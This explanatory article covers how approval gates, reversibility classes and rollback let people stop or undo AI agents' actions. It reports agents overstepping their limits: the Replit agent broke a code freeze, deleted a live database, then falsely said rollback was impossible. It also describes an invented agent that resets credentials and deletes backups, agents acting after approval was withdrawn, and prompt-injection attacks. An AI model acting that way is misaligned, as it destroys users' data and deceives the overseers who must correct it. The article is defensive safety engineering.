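# Keeping a human able to stop or reverse an AI agent's action before it takes effect

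## What it means to keep a stop or rollback pathway

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an agent can sign in to a broken website's server, change the settings and restart it, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. A stop or rollback pathway is whatever lets a person halt such an action before it takes effect or reverse it afterwards. It includes the software that holds the action, a person with the authority to refuse it, a saved copy of the earlier state, and the access that person needs to restore the copy. Engineers had most of these parts decades before language models existed, but agents place new demands on them.

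### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The model itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that an application sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application's own code runs the operation and sends back the result. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer instead of another call.

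The harness is the ordinary software that receives an agent's tool calls and runs or refuses them. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes it from the environment, which is the files, databases and services the agent acts on. An organisation can usually add a check to its harness, but it often has no control over the environment, which may belong to another company.

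The harness also needs a credential to change anything in that environment. A credential is a password, key, token or role that proves identity and grants access, and most services check nothing else. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes how the programming interface at the cloud hosting company Railway handled an agent's request exactly as it would a routine script's, because both carried a valid token.

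An invented example shows the whole sequence. An engineer asks an agent to fix a failing login in a test environment, a copy of the company's website on which staff try out changes. The agent makes five moves:

1. It reads the login service's log, which shows that the service has the wrong password for its database.
2. It edits a settings file to correct the password. The login still fails.
3. It resets the password of the database's administrator account, which the engineer also uses.
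4. It deletes the database, whose user table looks corrupt, along with the old snapshots (saved copies), and creates a fresh one.
5. It loads a list of users and sends each a password-reset email, to test the login. The list holds 400 real customers.

The engineer didn't ask for any of the last three moves, but each is an understandable response to the result before it. Someone could still step in at several points during the deletion in move 4.

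| Moment | What a person can still do |
|---|---|
| Before the task starts | Give the agent a credential that cannot delete databases, or reject its plan |
| The model has produced the call, and the harness has not run it | Refuse the call at an approval gate, a check outside the model that holds a call until an authorised person allows it |
| The harness has sent the request, and the hosting service has not acted | Cancel it, if the service has a queue or a delay |
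| The service has hidden the database but not yet erased it | Restore it |
| The service has erased the data | Restore a separate backup if one survives; otherwise rebuild by hand |

The second moment does not always exist. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and it notes that the work is usually complete by the time the customer's application sees the call. A gate in the customer's harness would then be too late to stop the work.

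### Preventing, stopping, rolling back, compensating

"Being able to stop the agent" often means one of four abilities, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Prevention means the action never takes effect. If the engineer's credential cannot delete databases, move 4 fails. But that restriction doesn't affect the emails, and it gives the engineer no way to halt the run or undo the password reset.

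A stop is a human order that prevents further actions from starting and, where possible, cancels those under way. Suppose the engineer presses stop when 150 of the 400 emails have gone out. The other 250 are not sent, but the first 150 stay in customers' inboxes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that once effects have spread into other systems, halting the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place.

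*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI systems, distinguishes two ways a stop can fail outright. In 60 of its 695 cases, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop, override or take over, but the attempt did not restore human control. The cases include single AI outputs as well as agents' longer runs, so these counts show that both failures happen but are weak evidence of how often agents in daily use produce them.

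Rollback means restoring the state that existed before the action. If the hosting company keeps a nightly copy of the test database out of the agent's reach, the engineer can roll back move 4, losing only the day's changes, even though nobody could have prevented or interrupted it. But rollback can be futile if the agent isn't also stopped, because an agent that is still running and still finds the user table corrupt may delete the restored database again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing under "interruptibility". It assigns whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsibility for reverting the agent's effects there when necessary, as well as for halting the agent.

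"Rollback" can also mean restoring the agent's own state. A "rewind" feature that returns the agent's conversation to the moment before move 4 does not restore the deleted database. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes reverting a fact the agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect already committed outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects was rarer still.

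Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the exact prior state. In *The Transaction Concept*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1981) gave the example of correcting an employee's underpayment with a second transaction that pays the missing sum. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, examined the effects that remain after compensation. When a customer returns goods, the shop refunds the price, but the sale may have triggered an order for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list, and somebody has to decide what to do about each. For the 400 emails, compensation would be a second email with an explanation and an apology, which is possible even if the engineer never had a chance to prevent, stop or roll back the first. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software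 architects, warns that compensating transactions do not always succeed and can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

The meaning of "rollback" varies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus, where available, actions that compensate for whatever has already taken effect. Buyers of a product with "rollback" therefore have reason to ask which effects it reverses and which it only offsets.

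### The point of no return and the intervention window

The point of no return is the moment after which the people responsible can neither prevent nor reverse an action's effect. Microsoft uses the same phrase for the "pivot" step in a saga, a long business process that designers have split into small transactions, most of which have a compensating transaction that can undo them. After the pivot, compensation no longer applies and the remaining steps have to run to completion. A saga's designer knows in advance which step is the pivot, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has marked the pivot beforehand.

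The intervention window runs from when a person can learn of an action to the action's point of no return. *MobileGrail* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, defines the window more strictly and measures it in steps of the agent's run. The window opens when the evidence first establishes that the proposed action advances a violation the user's authorisation cannot justify, and closes when the action would cross the safety boundary. In its example of an unauthorised money transfer, the window opens at step 6 and closes at step 9, where a tap on "Confirm" would execute the transfer. A single run can contain several such events, each with its own window. *MobileGrail* closes the window when the harmful action commits, but a working rollback moves the point of no return later and gives people longer to intervene.

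A window is only useful if it lasts longer than the response takes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides one possible response into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. Suppose the engineer needs five minutes for all four. If the harness sends an alert as it runs the deletion, and the hosting service erases the data two seconds later, the two-second window is too short for the engineer to intervene. If the service hides the database for three days before erasing it, the same alert leaves ample time. An approval gate instead postpones N for as long as the call waits. If the only trace is a log that nobody can read until Monday, L may fall after N, in which case there is no window.

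The four activities can overlap, and some can be automated. An automatic limit can pause a run at a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, which gives a person time to respond. That person still needs the authority and working access to act.

### Three kinds of action that need special care

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which classifies agents' actions by reversibility, sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full prior state. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Three common kinds of action each tend to break one of these conditions.

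Running a tool with effects outside the organisation breaks the last condition. Gray called such actions "real" and gave cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. A database cannot retrieve a banknote once it has been dispensed. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, has the system save a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions like these. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells an undo feature, also told IT Brew, for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to reverse.

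Changing a credential can break the second condition. In move 3 the earlier state is just a short string of characters, which the engineer may even remember, but the engineer can no longer sign in to restore it and has to find a colleague with separate access. If the control that stops the agent relies on the same account, the reset disables that control too. An agent that can grant itself wider rights is also dangerous, because it can increase the reach of all its later calls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

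Deleting backups or logs destroys the record that the first condition requires for undoing every earlier mistake. Gray described how a system can reconstruct its state from an old copy and a log of every change since. Nobody can replay those changes without the old copy to start from, or without the log, which is often the only record of what they were. When the agent removes the old snapshots in move 4, the website still works as before, so the loss is easy to miss until somebody needs to undo something from last month. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to quarantine any request to delete logs or audit records until a human has reviewed and approved it.

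### Why agents make an old problem harder

All of this would apply to a careless administrator or a faulty script. Abdelwahab, writing just after an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a Railway customer, suggests how agents differ from human operators. Agents move faster and take more turns. Their actions are also less closely tied to what someone asked for, because they work from an interpretation of the task that can drift, whereas a person who types a command knows why. A person knows that production (the live system) and staging (the rehearsal copy) differ even where the interface treats them alike, but an agent often doesn't know how much depends on the object it is about to delete. After a mistake, an agent tends to carry on, sometimes making matters worse, while a person stops and asks for help.

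This is Railway's impression of its users, and the hosting company had an interest in emphasizing the agent's role because its own interface had carried out the deletion immediately. The last contrast is probably too sharp, because Anthropic reports that its Claude models check in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But that figure only covers pausing when a task is unclear, which is a different skill from noticing one's own error.

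Liu observes that agents can execute long chains of actions faster than operators can inspect them. In the terms above, N arrives before the person has finished understanding. Longer runs are also more likely to contain an error. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no error, and a run of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so fewer runs end badly than contain an error, but the repairs can cause further trouble. Liu describes chains in which one fix calls for another until the agent proposes to rebuild the environment or reset the machine, which is roughly how a wrong password led to a deleted database in the login example.

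Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that the company's coding agent was working on its own for longer. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients. Holding every call for human review would waste nearly all of the reviewer's attention. Abdelwahab offers a better rule: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and keep the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. Applying this rule requires the harness to distinguish destructive calls from recoverable ones before running them.

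## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The crudest sorting rule lets the agent read anything but requires human approval before any call that changes something. A harness can apply this rule without knowing much about each tool, but the rule is too strict with some actions and too lenient with others. Correcting a password in a settings file needs the same approval as deleting a year of snapshots. Yet the agent can fetch any web page without approval, even if the address contains a customer's details, which whoever runs the website can then read.

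Waghmare and Sufi instead sort calls by what it would take to undo them. Their scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five levels. It comes with a registry of tools they have classified and a classifier that a harness can run before each call.

### The five classes

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing: the call changes no external state within the declared boundary | Act alone |
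| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded prior state that the agent's side controls and no outsider has observed | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known follow-up action that reaches an acceptable equivalent state, at a cost with a known limit | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class also takes in changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
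| R4, irreversible | Nothing helps: the call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 call. The label only rules out the agent doing it unsupervised.

An action is R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: the prior state is recorded, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action may meet only some of these, as when an audit log records an account's exact previous role but the agent lacks the right to reassign it. Because authority depends on who is acting, the same call can fall into different classes for different agents. Deleting a page from a company wiki might be R1 for an agent whose account can restore old versions and R3 for one that has to ask an administrator.

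An action can be R2 even if undoing it leaves some difference, as long as the people responsible accept that difference. A payment with a refund button is R2 only if somebody knows what the refund costs and what would still be different afterward.

All five classes describe a call that succeeds as requested. A buggy tool that wipes the wrong folder is outside the scheme.

### How the classifier picks a class

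The classifier is ordinary code and doesn't use a language model. It first looks up the tool in the registry, which gives each tool a base class according to the hardest action to undo that the tool can take. A tool that can run any database command therefore starts in the class of the command that is hardest to undo.

The classifier then checks the arguments against the tool's rules in order and applies the first rule that matches. If an argument is missing or fits no rule, the action keeps its base class. A rule that lowers the class should match one specific harmless form, because a command with no alarming words can still cause harm. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, can call a function that changes data.

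If the registry has no entry for a tool, the classifier can use hints from the tool's maker, provided the organisation trusts that maker. Otherwise it treats the tool as R4. Engineers call this failing closed, which means the system refuses or pauses an action when a check is missing or broken. A new tool will cause interruptions until somebody describes it properly, which is annoying but errs on the side of safety.

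An organisation can also override a class for its own systems if it records a reason. It can raise any class, but it cannot lower the class of an action that still discloses information. The most useful override relies on capture, which means saving the prior state just before the call. The organisation declares what the harness will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The call drops to R1 only if the harness confirms that the copy exists before the call runs. If the save fails, the original class applies. The classifier doesn't make the copy and can't check whether it is complete, so whoever runs the harness must do both.

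The last step applies the policy. By default, the supplied code prompts a person for R2, R3 and R4 actions, and leaves R0 and R1 to the harness's existing permissions. An optional session guard also tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

Applied to five calls that the agent in the login example might make, the rules give roughly this:

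| Call | Starting class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the login service's settings file | R4, because nothing guarantees a copy of the old contents | R1 once the harness confirms a saved copy, if the edit sets off nothing else |
| Look up a user with a database query | R4, if the tool accepts any database command | R0, if a rule recognises a narrow read-only form |
| Give the agent's account the administrator role | R3, because the definition names access changes | A saved file cannot justify a lower class |
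| Email 400 customers | R4, because outsiders receive the content | Nothing, as long as outsiders receive it |
| Delete the old snapshots | R4, because the loss is permanent | A recorded override, if the host keeps deleted snapshots recoverable for a set period |

An administrator could reverse the role change with one command, so it looks much milder than R3 if judged only by how hard it is to undo. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines a blanket rule for access and availability with recovery that needs a human. The blanket rule is sensible given what an agent can do with wider rights, but it is based on danger, which the classes otherwise don't consider.

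### Hints from the people who make the tools

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, a small fraction of what exists. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools, and its official registry lists tens of thousands of servers, the programs that offer those tools. Nobody is going to classify all these tools by hand, so it would help if their makers classified them.

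Since March 2025, MCP has had a way to sort actions like this. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, covering whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol treats a tool without hints as one that makes changes, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems.

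Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers at random and found no hints on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). Each server annotated either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found no hints on 26% of 98,291 tools. But 45% of all the tools counted came from one publisher, which had filled in every field on each. Without that publisher, the share without hints was 47.2%.

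A hint can also be false, since a server's author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), client software should distrust hints unless it trusts the server. When the maintainers first discussed the idea, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. MCP's guidance is to use hints for decisions such as when to show a confirmation dialog, and to rely on firmer controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for guarantees.

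Even honest hints are too coarse to reproduce the five classes. Waghmare and Sufi translate read-only tools to R0, tools that reach outside systems to R4, and the rest to R1 or R3 depending on whether they are destructive. No combination of hints gives R2, because none of them covers compensation. They could compare hints with registry labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether a person gets asked. Going by the hints instead of the registry would remove a prompt for 20 tools and add one for 41. Ten tools that their makers had marked read-only were R4 in the registry. The registry labels are drafts, so some of these differences may be errors in the registry.

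In practice, most software ignores the destructive hint. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool destructive had no effect on whether the program prompted the user.

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every application followed the pessimistic defaults and prompted for any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the tool runs without an enforced approval would drop from 60.7% to 5.4%. This large drop would take only a small change in code, but it would add many prompts. Among tools their filter had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.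 People who see too many prompts start to approve by reflex.

### How well the classes hold up

The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 of Waghmare and Sufi's rule checks. They had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the code implements those rules as intended. Their evidence that the labels are right, which is harder to establish, is thin.

Sufi rated 148 of a sample of 150 tools, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Of those ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The match rate is weak evidence about accuracy because the check wasn't independent. Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the ratings, approved an AI system's proposals in batches.

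The sample included all 31 tools that the registry called R1. Sufi kept one of them there and moved the other 30 to R2 or above, where the default policy requires a prompt that R1 tools don't need. Some of the differences were over whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could perform the recovery, which are two of the three conditions for R1. A separate recovery test found that even the documented undo for a Git commit, an R1 entry, loses information if a merge is pending. R1 is meant to let an agent make changes without interrupting anyone, and it looks like the hardest class to assign from a tool's description.

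Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, to see where different rules would have paused it. The runs came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
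| Hold only high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Hold every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard's score of 29 out of 29 needs two large qualifications. First, the attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, but the researchers could tie it to a particular action in only 29 of them. Second, all 11 of the extra catches depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak once the agent has read data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the result fell back to 18, and the five classes themselves caught nothing that "hold every write" missed. Suspicion of web requests is reasonable, for the reason given at the start of this section, but a read/write rule with the same suspicion added might have done just as well.

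The guard didn't save anyone work either. In the runs without an attack, it produced nine more prompts than the read/write rule. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which account for 1,819 of its 1,904 prompts, the two rules produced the same number in every run. Any saving has to come from changes that qualify as R1, which in the replay meant file edits with a confirmed capture. The recordings contained only 59 file appends, and simulated capture removed one prompt from the runs without an attack. A coding agent that mostly edits files might benefit much more, but these runs are poorly suited to testing that.

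### Searching for a way back before acting

A class tells the person at the approval gate that recovery is possible without saying how. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that tries to work out the recovery sequence before the call runs. An expert first writes down how each tool in a domain can be undone and gives each entry a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. The gate scores a recovery step according to the type of entry:

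- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- A change that is reversible under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects something like a cancellation fee.
- A tool that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. The tested version blocks a call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, if the expert is 95% confident in a compensating step that loses 10%, the step scores 0.855 and the call goes ahead. If the loss is 20%, the step scores 0.76 and the gate blocks the call.

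Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on the three customer-service domains of tau-squared-bench. Task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The best results were on airline tasks, where four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the two strongest models got worse. Results were poor on retail tasks, where the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Many retail customers contact customer service to return something, but the gate blocked that model's attempts to process a return 150 times because a return has outside effects.

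The search may not have contributed anything, even on the airline tasks. One variant allowed only exact inverses, and the airline entries contain none, so the gate refused nearly every change. That variant gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may score better when something stops it from making changes. The recovery sequence is also untested when the gate makes its decision, because the gate neither runs nor fully simulates it. The sequence could still be useful in an approval prompt, where a person can check it for mistakes much more easily than a bare "R2".

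### An algebra of undoing

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study how much finished work an agent can keep when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes by what it would take to reverse their effect on the world. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, need no undoing. A reversible action has an inverse that returns the world exactly to its earlier state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action makes the result acceptable. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would take too many resources.

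The definition of the first class is flawed. Zhai and colleagues say that idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, but their formula only requires that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that requirement, so a harness that applied the formula literally would classify deletions as harmless and let them run. Trofimov and Novikov use deletion as their example of an idempotent operation, and MCP's "safe to repeat" hint has the same meaning as the formula.

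The paper uses these classes to derive a limit on what any agent can do after a change of plan. If the new request conflicts with a compensable action already taken, somebody has to pay for the compensation. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent can't fully satisfy the request, however capable the model is. This limit follows almost directly from the definitions. The way to make an agent easier to correct is therefore to give it better tools, such as a cancellation function. In tests with simulated tools, an agent that rolled back only as far as the first conflicting action threw away 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for an agent that started over. An AI judge rated the quality of their results about the same.

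They draw too strong a conclusion from their "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that with a ratio of 0.75, at least a quarter of an agent's steps will on average carry unavoidable costs. That would follow if the agent used every tool equally often, but an agent with three tools for reading and one for email might read 99 times and send one message.

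The two schemes also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class it as R4, because nobody can make the recipient unread it. Each classification suits its scheme's purpose. A correction may be good enough for a user who has changed the dinner plans, but an approval gate has to cover emails that contain someone's medical records. An organisation that adopts an existing list of classes should check what the list was designed for.

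### Reversible does not mean harmless

An action can be fully reversible and still do damage before anyone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity. Suppose an agent loads the wrong price list into a live online shop, and an engineer restores the old one from a saved copy 20 minutes later. The restored file is identical to the original, but the customers who bought at the wrong prices still have their orders.

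A partial answer is that the price list was never R1, because outsiders acted on the change. Trofimov and Novikov call this kind of failure "phantom compensation". In their example, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, and the supplier's action stands. The only real defence is to control when outsiders can see the change. But the classifier has to assign the class before the call, when nobody has seen the change. It will classify the price list correctly only if whoever wrote the rule knew that this file feeds a live shop.

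Even when everyone applies the rules correctly, other actions can be classed as reversible although some of their effects can't be undone. Suppose an agent overwrites a company's internal on-call rota after saving a copy. The agent can restore the old version and no outsider has seen the new one, so the edit is R1 and goes ahead without a prompt. That night an alarm goes off and the wrong person is called, which restoring the rota the next morning can't undo.

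An action that can't be undone may also do little harm. Messaging a client "running five minutes late" is R4, and so is sending that client the entire customer database. An organisation that relied on reversibility alone would need a person to approve both.

Severity alone doesn't look like a good substitute. In the replay, the rule that held only high-severity calls needed far fewer prompts than the others, but it missed 20 of the 29 attack actions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest that an approval gate should judge each action by both whether someone can undo it and how much damage it does if it is wrong. Their gate first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. It could let the "running late" message through despite its R4 label, hold the rota edit despite its R1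 label, and block snapshot deletion entirely. Huang and Zhou warn that sorting too coarsely blocks safe actions and that very fine sorting becomes a burden to maintain.

Severity is probably easier to misjudge than reversibility, because it depends on what people will do with the result. If someone underestimates the severity of a reversible action, the harm lasts until a person notices and restores the old state, but they can't correct the same mistake with an irreversible action. So when nobody is sure how serious an action is, it makes sense to require a person to review it first only if it can't be undone.

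## Holding a tool call until a person decides

Sorting calls is useful only if something holds the dangerous ones back. The easiest way to try to do this is to write a rule into the agent's instructions, such as "don't touch the live system without asking me". In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, tried this with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build apps by describing them in plain language.

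### A code freeze that existed only in words

Nine days into the project, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent could still change the live database, because the development and preview versions of the app used the same one, which SaaStr hadn't realised. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran a destructive command and wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin's requirement for human approval was only a written instruction, which the agent admitted breaking when questioned, according to Fortune (2025).

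No software enforced the freeze. The warnings were part of the text the model read before choosing its next step, and the database accepted the command because the credential was valid. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint that nobody can enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. The agent broke the new freeze seconds after he posted that complaint.

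Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs and 14 let users write policies. Most of these policies are plain-language files that the agent reads, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and when Lemkin tried the rollback, it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's post credits the rollback, and Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the mistake. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverts database changes. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent hadn't had access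 to the right internal documents. SaaStr thinks the false statement nearly caused it to lose the data. Anyone dealing with such an incident needs to use a source other than the agent to find out what can be recovered. The agent's much-quoted explanation that it had "panicked" is suspect too, since the model produced it afterwards in answer to a question.

Replit now gives each published app its own production database, so the agent's ordinary development work doesn't directly modify live data. For this particular mistake, that is better than an approval gate. But somebody eventually has to change the live system, and those changes still need a gate.

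### The gate as an algorithm

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes a gate made of an exact statement of intent, an approval, a recheck and a receipt. Including the steps around these four, the procedure has eight parts. Suppose the agent from the login example wants to email its list of 400 users.

| Step | What happens to the email call | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
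| 1. The agent submits the call | The agent can only request the email; it has no credential for the mail service | The agent sends the emails itself, and the gate never receives the call |
| 2. The harness fixes the arguments | It replaces "all users" with 400 addresses and stores the final text | The person approves a description, and the agent fills in the details later |
| 3. Policy denies, allows or holds the call | The rule for outside email holds it | Every call waits for a person, including calls that nobody should ever approve |
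| 4. A person sees the target and expected effect | The screen shows that the addresses belong to real customers | The person approves a "login test" without learning who will receive it |
| 5. The harness ties the approval to this exact call, with an expiry | The approval covers these addresses and this text for 15 minutes | The agent changes the text after approval, or uses the approval next week |
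| 6. The harness rechecks the state | It confirms that the list is current and nobody has withdrawn the approval | Customers who closed their accounts in the meantime still get the email |
| 7. The call runs once | The harness marks the approval as used and sends the emails | A repeated call sends everyone a second email |
| 8. The harness stores a receipt | It records the approver, the call and the mail service's message numbers | The only account of what happened comes from the agent |

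Step 5 relies on a digest, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing a single character of the data changes the digest. In UT Austin's sample code, the approval stores the digest of the intent, the approver's identity, the time, an expiry 15 minutes later and a single-use random number. Just before the call, the harness computes the digest again and blocks the call if the digest has changed.

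The lecture's example intent, for a make-up quiz, lists the course, the quiz, the one student who may take it, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions. It also requires that nobody has attempted or published the quiz yet. A teacher who reads this intent knows what will happen, but couldn't tell from "fix the quiz for the student who was ill".

### Approving a tool and approving a call

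Many approval prompts leave out step 2 or do it badly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares approving a tool with approving a call's exact arguments, using the example of a user, Alice, whose agent reads a message containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Alice approves the Send tool so that the agent can reply to someone. Before the agent replies, the hidden instructions trigger a Send call containing her private data, and the monitor allows it because she approved Send. That call uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks her real reply. If Alice instead approves the exact arguments of her reply, the monitor allows the attacker's call only if it sends exactly the text she approved.

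*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published and since-fixed security flaws in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code) in which an approval didn't cover what the agent then did. In 12 of them, the approval was too loose from the start, and nothing had changed between approval and execution. In one Cursor flaw, the command on the screen had hidden arguments. In OpenClaw, a person could approve a run on one machine and the software would carry it out on another.

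In the other five, something changed after the approval. A careless implementation of step 5 would miss one of these changes. A person approves the command `sh ./script.sh`, which runs a script file, and someone rewrites the file before the command runs. The command text hasn't changed, so its digest still matches. The digest also has to cover the script's contents and anything else that determines the command's effect.

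*Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, uses a permit that names the operation and its exact arguments and works only once, even if the tool then fails. After a failure such as a dropped connection, a harness often can't tell whether the call had some effect, so a second attempt might pay an invoice twice. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the more convenient approach of retrying with a label derived from the approval record, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. This only works if the service checks such labels.

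### When the system has changed since

A person approves a tool call based on the state of the system when they looked at it. By the time the call runs, a colleague may have withdrawn the approval or put new data in the folder that the agent is about to delete. Santos-Grueiro examined versions of two widely used agent toolkits, LangChain and OpenHands, and found that neither rechecked the approval or the outside state before running an approved call.

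Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes themselves, using 18 tasks in which the owner of a service withdrew an approval or changed a condition partway through. The agent's instructions allowed it to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many of each model's 36 runs ended with the agent completing the change anyway.

| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change |
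|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

These figures show that a capable model that respects a withdrawn approval can't replace a recheck, because it may never be notified of the withdrawal. They aren't a fair test of the agent's diligence, since in some of the silent runs it had no way to find out that approval had been withdrawn. Giving the agent a tool to look up the current status helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 of 36 runs and then went ahead wrongly in only two. Sonnet still went ahead in 22. In the runs with a notice, most of Qwen's failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

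After the harness rechecks an approval, someone can still withdraw it before the harness sends the call. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the approval in the same indivisible step as the write. In a test with coding tasks, three of the models tried to publish code to production after the owner had silently revoked permission. A release service that checked only whether the code and target had changed published the code in all 12 runs. A service that also checked the permission published it in none, which its design guarantees. The more useful result is that in 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging copy, which its instructions named as the fallback. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

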